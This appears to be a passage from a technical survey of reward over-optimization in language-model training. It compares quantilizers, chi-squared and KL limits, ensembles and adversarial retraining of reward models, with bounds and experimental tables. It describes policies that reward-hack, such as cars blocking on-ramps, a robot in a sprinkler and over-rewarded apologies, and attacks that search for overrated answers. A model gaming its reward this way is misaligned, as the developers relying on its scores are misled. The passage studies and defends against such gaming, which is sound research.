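Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that cautious training can make later reward hacking worse. They used DPO to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, varying how strongly the training kept each version near its starting point. They then trained each version on school mathematics problems, using the mean score of three smaller reward models as the reward. Their damage measure adds up the periods when the proxy reward, relative to its starting value, was ahead of accuracy, relative to its own. The damage was 31.1 for the least cautious version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most cautious.

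This is weak evidence for a general rule. Three results would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, although the paper reports the trend as statistically significant. The setting that varied in the first stage also controlled the strength of the KL penalty in the second, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the first stage. The measure also gave strange results. The proxy trailed accuracy for most of training, and in one run the gap reached about −3 million, which suggests division by a starting value close to zero.

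The proposed explanation also conflicts with the paper's data. According to the explanation, caution makes a policy's outputs less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data. But the variety of outputs, measured by entropy, was nearly identical in all three versions before the second stage, and the most cautious version's outputs were the closest to the training data. In the appendix's proof, entropy rises with caution, which also contradicts the explanation.

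Caution in this experiment also meant staying near the starting policy rather than avoiding outputs with uncertain scores. The second stage optimized the plain mean of the reward models, so the result is weak evidence about variance penalties. It does give developers a reason to check how a cautiously trained policy behaves in later training instead of assuming it will be safe.

### When disagreement is informative

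Disagreement is most useful for detecting errors that have different causes in different reward models, such as chance features of small datasets or random seeds. Optimization does find these errors. When Coste and colleagues trained policies against the mean score, the variance among the five proxies nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the reward models' rankings of a policy's outputs diverged as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretrained copies. Rising disagreement during training is therefore a warning that the policy is moving toward outputs that at least some of the models misjudge.

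Low disagreement is much harder to interpret, particularly when the policy has trained against a variance penalty. In Coste and colleagues' noisy runs, the penalty held the growth in variance to about 20%. The policy could have produced this result by avoiding exploits or by moving to exploits that all five proxies overrated. The gold scores showed that the policies had improved, but developers outside the laboratory have no gold model.

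The errors that disagreement can detect also depend on what the developer varied when building the ensemble. Using five fine-tuning seeds reveals errors that depend on the fine-tuning seed, and using five pretraining seeds also reveals some that come from pretraining. Training each model on a different part of the data reveals errors caused by the particular comparisons in that part. None of these methods reveals a preference present throughout the labels, or a shortcut so easy that every reward model learns to reward it, as with the short news summaries.

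## Safeguards that do not assume random error

A variance penalty gives no protection against an error that every reward model shares. Some safeguards limit how much optimization can amplify any output, so the developer doesn't need to know which outputs the reward model overrates. Others search for overrated outputs that optimization might reach and retrain the reward model on them. Neither approach needs errors to be random, but the limits also restrict good outputs, and the searches miss some overrated ones.

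### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simple limit called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an AI system that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. If the system looks for the most profitable plan, it might well find one that causes a crash.

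A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. Outputs in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely and all others drop out. For any kind of harm c(y) that is never negative, the average harm therefore satisfies

E_q[c] ≤ E₀[c] / q

where E_q is the average under the quantilizer and E₀ the average under the base policy. This holds however the harm is related to the score. Take the earlier invented exploit, which had an error of 11 and made up one base output in 10,000. With q = 0.01, exploits can make up at most 1% of the selected outputs and add at most 0.11 points to the average error.

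In practice, a developer could draw 1,000 outputs and pick one at random from the ten with the highest scores. Each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of selection, so no output becomes more than 100 times as likely as it would be in a single draw. Best-of-100 has the same cap but leaves most top-scoring outputs below it. Of all policies that obey the cap, the quantilizer has the highest average score because it raises the top-scoring outputs to the cap. In the invented example, its average true value is 1.95, compared with 1.8 for best-of-100.

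The guarantee is weaker if the developer knows only the average error, in which overrated and underrated outputs can cancel. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's theorem to this case. Suppose the average error on base outputs is at most k and the reward model underrates no output by more than c. Then X + c is never negative, so its average can grow by at most a factor of 1/q, which gives

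E_q[X] ≤ k/q + c(1 − q)/q

With k = 0, c = 1 and q = 0.01, the bound is 99 points. A reward model could reach this bound by overrating the top-scoring 1% of outputs by 99 points and underrating the rest by 1 point. If nothing limits how far the reward model can underrate outputs, only imitating the base policy has any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers that imitated the top-scoring human demonstrations on three simulated tasks. In one, the proxy reward for a one-legged hopping robot was how far it leaned forward. Agents trained to maximize the proxy gamed it on all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Of those two, the theory offered a guarantee only for a pinball game. The quantilizers were small networks trained on a few hundred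 to a few thousand demonstrations, so imperfect imitation may explain part of the shortfall.

### Why chi-squared limits bound the error

A quantilizer caps the amplification of each output separately. Developers can instead limit an average, the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1

The ratio w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) is the factor by which optimization has multiplied the probability of output y, so χ² is the average of w over the new policy's outputs, minus one. It is zero when the policy hasn't changed.

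The average error after optimization is E₀[wX], because weighting base outputs by w gives the new policy's distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares:

E_π[X] = E₀[wX] ≤ √(E₀[X²] · E₀[w²])

Since E₀[w²] equals E_π[w], which is 1 + χ², we get

E_π[X] ≤ √(E₀[X²] · (1 + χ²))

The bound holds even when errors are systematic or depend on true value. Unlike a variance penalty, it requires only one number about the reward model, its mean squared error on the base policy's outputs. If the developer measures that error against reliable outside judgements, the measurement includes errors that all the reward models share.

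A KL limit gives no such bound. Suppose an exploit has an error of A and contributes m to the mean squared error, so that its base frequency is m/A². To raise the average error by g, a policy has to produce the exploit a fraction g/A of the time. When that fraction is small, the two divergences are about

KL ≈ (g/A) · (log(gA/m) − 1)  and  χ² ≈ g²/m

With m = 0.01 and g = 1, the KL divergence is about 0.6 nats for an exploit with an error of 10 but only 0.01 nats for one with an error of 1,000. The chi-squared divergence is about 100 in both cases. KL averages the logarithm of the amplification, so it increases only slightly when an extremely rare output becomes merely rare. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the policy produced errors above 10,000 once in a thousand outputs. Its KL divergence was 0.02 nats, but its chi-squared divergence would be about a million.

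The form of the penalty also changes the optimal policy. Maximizing E[U] − β · χ² gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (U(y) − b) / (2β))

where the constant b makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight now rises in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially, so an output far above the rest gains much less. For the invented example, the highest average true value that each method reaches, at its best setting, is:

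| Method | Highest average true value | Share of exploits at that point |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 0.46 | 3% |
| Chi-squared penalty | 1.7 | 5% |
| Best-of-n | 2.0 | 4% |
| Quantilizer | 2.1 | 4% |

The KL penalty does so badly here because the exploit scores 8, while the scores of ordinary outputs have a standard deviation of 1. If the exploit scored 4 and had the same true value, the KL penalty would reach about 1.45. A developer who cannot observe true value would also have trouble finding the best setting for any of these methods.

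### When the bound promises an improvement

A bound on error is most useful when it shows that true value has risen. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a result of this kind. Let r be the correlation between proxy reward and true value on the base policy's outputs. Write ΔU and ΔV for the changes in their averages after optimization, each in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. If r is positive, then

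ΔV ≥ (1/r) · (ΔU − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

This applies the same inequality to the part of the proxy reward that is uncorrelated with true value. A developer can estimate everything on the right-hand side, and if that side is positive, true value has improved.

In the invented example, r is 0.86. Exponential reweighting at λ = 0.5 raises true value by 0.36 points, of which the theorem guarantees about 0.17. At λ = 0.75, where true value peaks, the right-hand side is already negative. A developer who follows the test will therefore stop too early, which is a safer mistake than stopping too late.

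The developer still has to estimate r or the mean squared error, and a sample of base outputs can miss rare exploits. If 1,000 outputs contain none, the developer can be 95% confident only that exploits make up no more than 0.3% of base outputs. If no error can exceed 11 points, the mean squared error in the example could then be as high as 0.61 instead of the measured 0.25, which would make the bound on average error about 1.6 times as large. If errors could reach 1,000 points, the bound could be more than 100 times as large.

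Strong optimization makes the bound too loose to be useful. The logarithm of 1 + χ² is never smaller than the KL divergence, so a policy 10 nats from the base policy has a 1 + χ² of at least 22,000. The bound on its average error is then at least 148 times the root-mean-square error. Small changes in token probabilities multiply over a long text, so a policy that makes each of an answer's 200 tokens 5% more likely makes the whole answer about 17,000 times as likely.

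### Tests of chi-squared limits

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several limits on five tasks. In the traffic task, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers, and the proxy reward is average speed. Without a limit, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The pandemic task's proxy left out the political cost of some decisions, and the glucose task's proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot could stand in a sprinkler from which every tomato plant looked watered. For the language model, a larger reward model supplied the true value. The median true rewards over five runs were:

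| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | Chi-squared limit on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

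Every limit in the table prevented the collapse. For the language model, the chi-squared limit beat the KL limit by 0.13 on average, but the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. This is weak evidence that the chi-squared limit gives a higher average, although its results varied less (a standard deviation of 0.07).

In the glucose task, the gain came from limiting which states the policy visited, since a KL limit on states and actions did almost as well (−48.9). Two policies can give nearly the same insulin doses at each step and lead to very different glucose levels, because small differences accumulate. The same problem affects a quantilizer that acts one step at a time. With q = 0.01 at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions could become 10²⁰ times as likely. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no limit on action probabilities alone can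 guarantee an improvement in true reward. The two kinds of limit are the same when a chatbot's whole answer counts as a single action, but they differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

Limits can prevent much of the possible improvement. In the pandemic task, training on the true reward improved on the base policy by 9.6 points, while training with the chi-squared limit in the table improved on it by only 1.1. The best limit tested, a KL limit on states, achieved 2.0. But in the traffic and glucose tasks, the chi-squared limit achieved about 85% of the possible gain. These results are for the best strength of each limit, which the team could identify only because they knew the true reward. They also found that chi-squared limits and limits on states worked over a wider range of strengths, so a developer using them would be less likely to choose a bad one.

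In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to DPO. They argue that over-optimization happens at least partly because algorithms use the comparisons badly, and not only because the comparisons contain too little information. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO so that it penalizes chi-squared as well as KL divergence. The number of comparisons that DPO and ordinary RLHF need can depend on how poorly the data cover the worst-covered policy that training might choose, whereas the number χPO needs depends on 1 + χ² for the policy the developer hopes to match. If the data cover some good policy well, χPO can therefore find one about as good, even if the data hardly cover other policies.

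The proof assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and, like PEPO's guarantee, doesn't cover systematic bias in the labels. Huang and colleagues also prove that this kind of guarantee is impossible for general preferences, which a single score may not be able to describe.

### Training reward models on attacks

A limit leaves the reward model's errors in place. Bukharin and colleagues tried to remove them with the attack described earlier. The attacker's reward is the target reward model's score minus roughly ten times a second reward model's score, provided the target scores the answer above the average ordinary answer. The heavy weight on the second score matters because, with equal weights, the attacker often found answers that both models scored well but to different degrees, and its success rate in a simulated setup fell from 93% to 16%.

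The team turned successful attacks into training data without human labeling. Each new comparison paired an attack, marked as worse, with an ordinary answer that the target had scored above average. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the same kind of attack no longer worked.

Policies trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional one. In the simulated setup, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a slower decline. A developer who knew when to stop training would gain little, but developers seldom know this. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The process took 672 hours on a single graphics processor, three times as much as ordinary RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks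 made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar.

The experiments also help explain why disagreement between reward models has been more useful for finding exploits than for penalizing them. Very large disagreement was a good indicator of a bad answer, but small differences in disagreement were almost uninformative. On ordinary answers, the gap between the two models' scores correlated with quality at only −0.05, so penalizing it would mostly have added noise. On answers written by the attacker, the correlation was −0.70.

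Like an ensemble, the attack misses answers that both models overrate. In the simulated setup, the two models differed only in the order of their training data, so they probably shared many errors. The attacks on three leading reward models seldom worked on the others, as expected from a search for errors that only one model makes. The automatic labels can also be wrong, since the second model sometimes scores a good answer low. The longer training runs are harder to interpret because language models judged the results. One of them, with 405 billion parameters, identified only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model as worse answers, while people identified 83%.

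In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) describe REFORM, a method that needs no second reward model. REFORM trains one language model on the human preferences and another on the same preferences with every choice reversed, so the second should write bad answers. At each word, REFORM takes the second model's most likely continuations and picks one that the reward model scores highly, which should produce a bad answer with a high score. It uses the first language model in the same way to produce good answers with low scores. REFORM keeps the examples that reverse the reward model's original ranking, labels them good or bad according to which language model wrote them, adds them to the original dataset and retrains the reward model.

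The team applied this to the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model was most confident, which enlarged two safety datasets by about 10%. They then altered test answers by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, or misspelling or capitalizing harmful words. The retrained reward models lost less accuracy on average, though not when harmful words were capitalized. On unaltered answers, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs each, drops this small could be due to chance.

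REFORM depends on the reversed model writing answers that really are bad, not on disagreement within an ensemble, so it can find errors that a whole ensemble shares. If annotators preferred flattery, however, the reversed model would learn to avoid it, and REFORM would be unlikely to produce a flattering bad answer. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the method can't generate every possible failure and don't claim that the result is robust in general.

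### Updating the reward model during policy training

New exploits can also appear after a search for them has finished, as the policy changes. R2M, the method proposed in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, updates the reward model at every step of policy training. The reward model reads the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing an answer. To save computation, R2M updates only the final scoring layer and the small part that reads these states.

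With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, from 30.2% to 38.2%. A smaller policy's win rate on Reddit summaries rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The accuracy of the reward model used with the Llama policy also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

These gains are surprising because R2M adds no human labels during training. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring answer as better than the lowest-scoring one. If the reward model overrates apologies, an apologetic answer is likely to have the highest score, and the update then strengthens the error. The paper illustrates this problem with a collapsed run in which apologies were over-rewarded, but it doesn't show R2M preventing that collapse.

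A comparison in the paper suggests that the danger is real. When the team updated only the scoring layer, using labels from the reward model's own scores and no hidden states, the win rate on summaries fell from 75.3% to 66.9%. R2M's benefit therefore seems to come from the hidden states. The team also sorted answers by hand into exploits and normal answers, and found hidden states were much more similar within each group (0.67 and 0.75) than between them (0.45). A developer with some labelled exploits could perhaps use this difference to detect others, but those labels can't come from the reward model's own scores.

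Human labels on the policy's current outputs can correct errors that self-labelling would reinforce. Huang and colleagues note that collecting new feedback during training reduces over-optimization but is often too expensive. Optimization makes exploits common, so a small check can find one. In the invented example, a check of 1,000 base outputs has a 10% chance of including an exploit. At λ = 1, exploits make up 15% of outputs, so a check of 20 has a 96% chance. But the annotators must be able to recognize the exploit, and preventing it may take far more labels than discovering it, as the arithmetic runs with occasional correct rewards showed.

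### Forgone gains and missed errors

The strongest objection to limits is that they restrict excellent outputs as much as exploits. With q = 0.01, an outstanding answer that the base policy writes once in a million attempts can't become more common than once in 10,000. Even with a perfect scorer, the average gain in true value would be only 2.7 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for best-of-60,000. A strict limit therefore defeats the purpose of training if that purpose is to produce abilities that the base policy almost never shows.

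Limits also protect only against exploits that are rare in the base policy. The robots in the drawer task already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could have chosen that failure every time. Errors this common are easy to find by checking ordinary outputs, if the checker can recognize them. The limit must also cover all of training. If a developer applies q = 0.01, trains a new base policy on the results and applies q = 0.01 again, an output can become 10,000 times as likely as it was originally.

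Retraining, by contrast, lets the policy keep improving but also lets it find the remaining exploits. Suppose the hypothetical exploit is a group of similarly rare exploits, and a search removes 90% of them. The group's share of outputs at λ = 1 falls from 15% to about 2%, but raising λ to 1.34 brings it back to 15% because exponential reweighting quickly amplifies the exploits that remain. A developer who trusts the improved reward model enough to optimize harder could lose the whole benefit of retraining.

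The two approaches work better together. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 caps the original exploits at 1% of outputs, and removing 90% of those exploits lowers the cap to 0.1%. Alternatively, the developer could set q = 0.001 and keep the cap at 1%, which allows good outputs to be amplified ten times as much.
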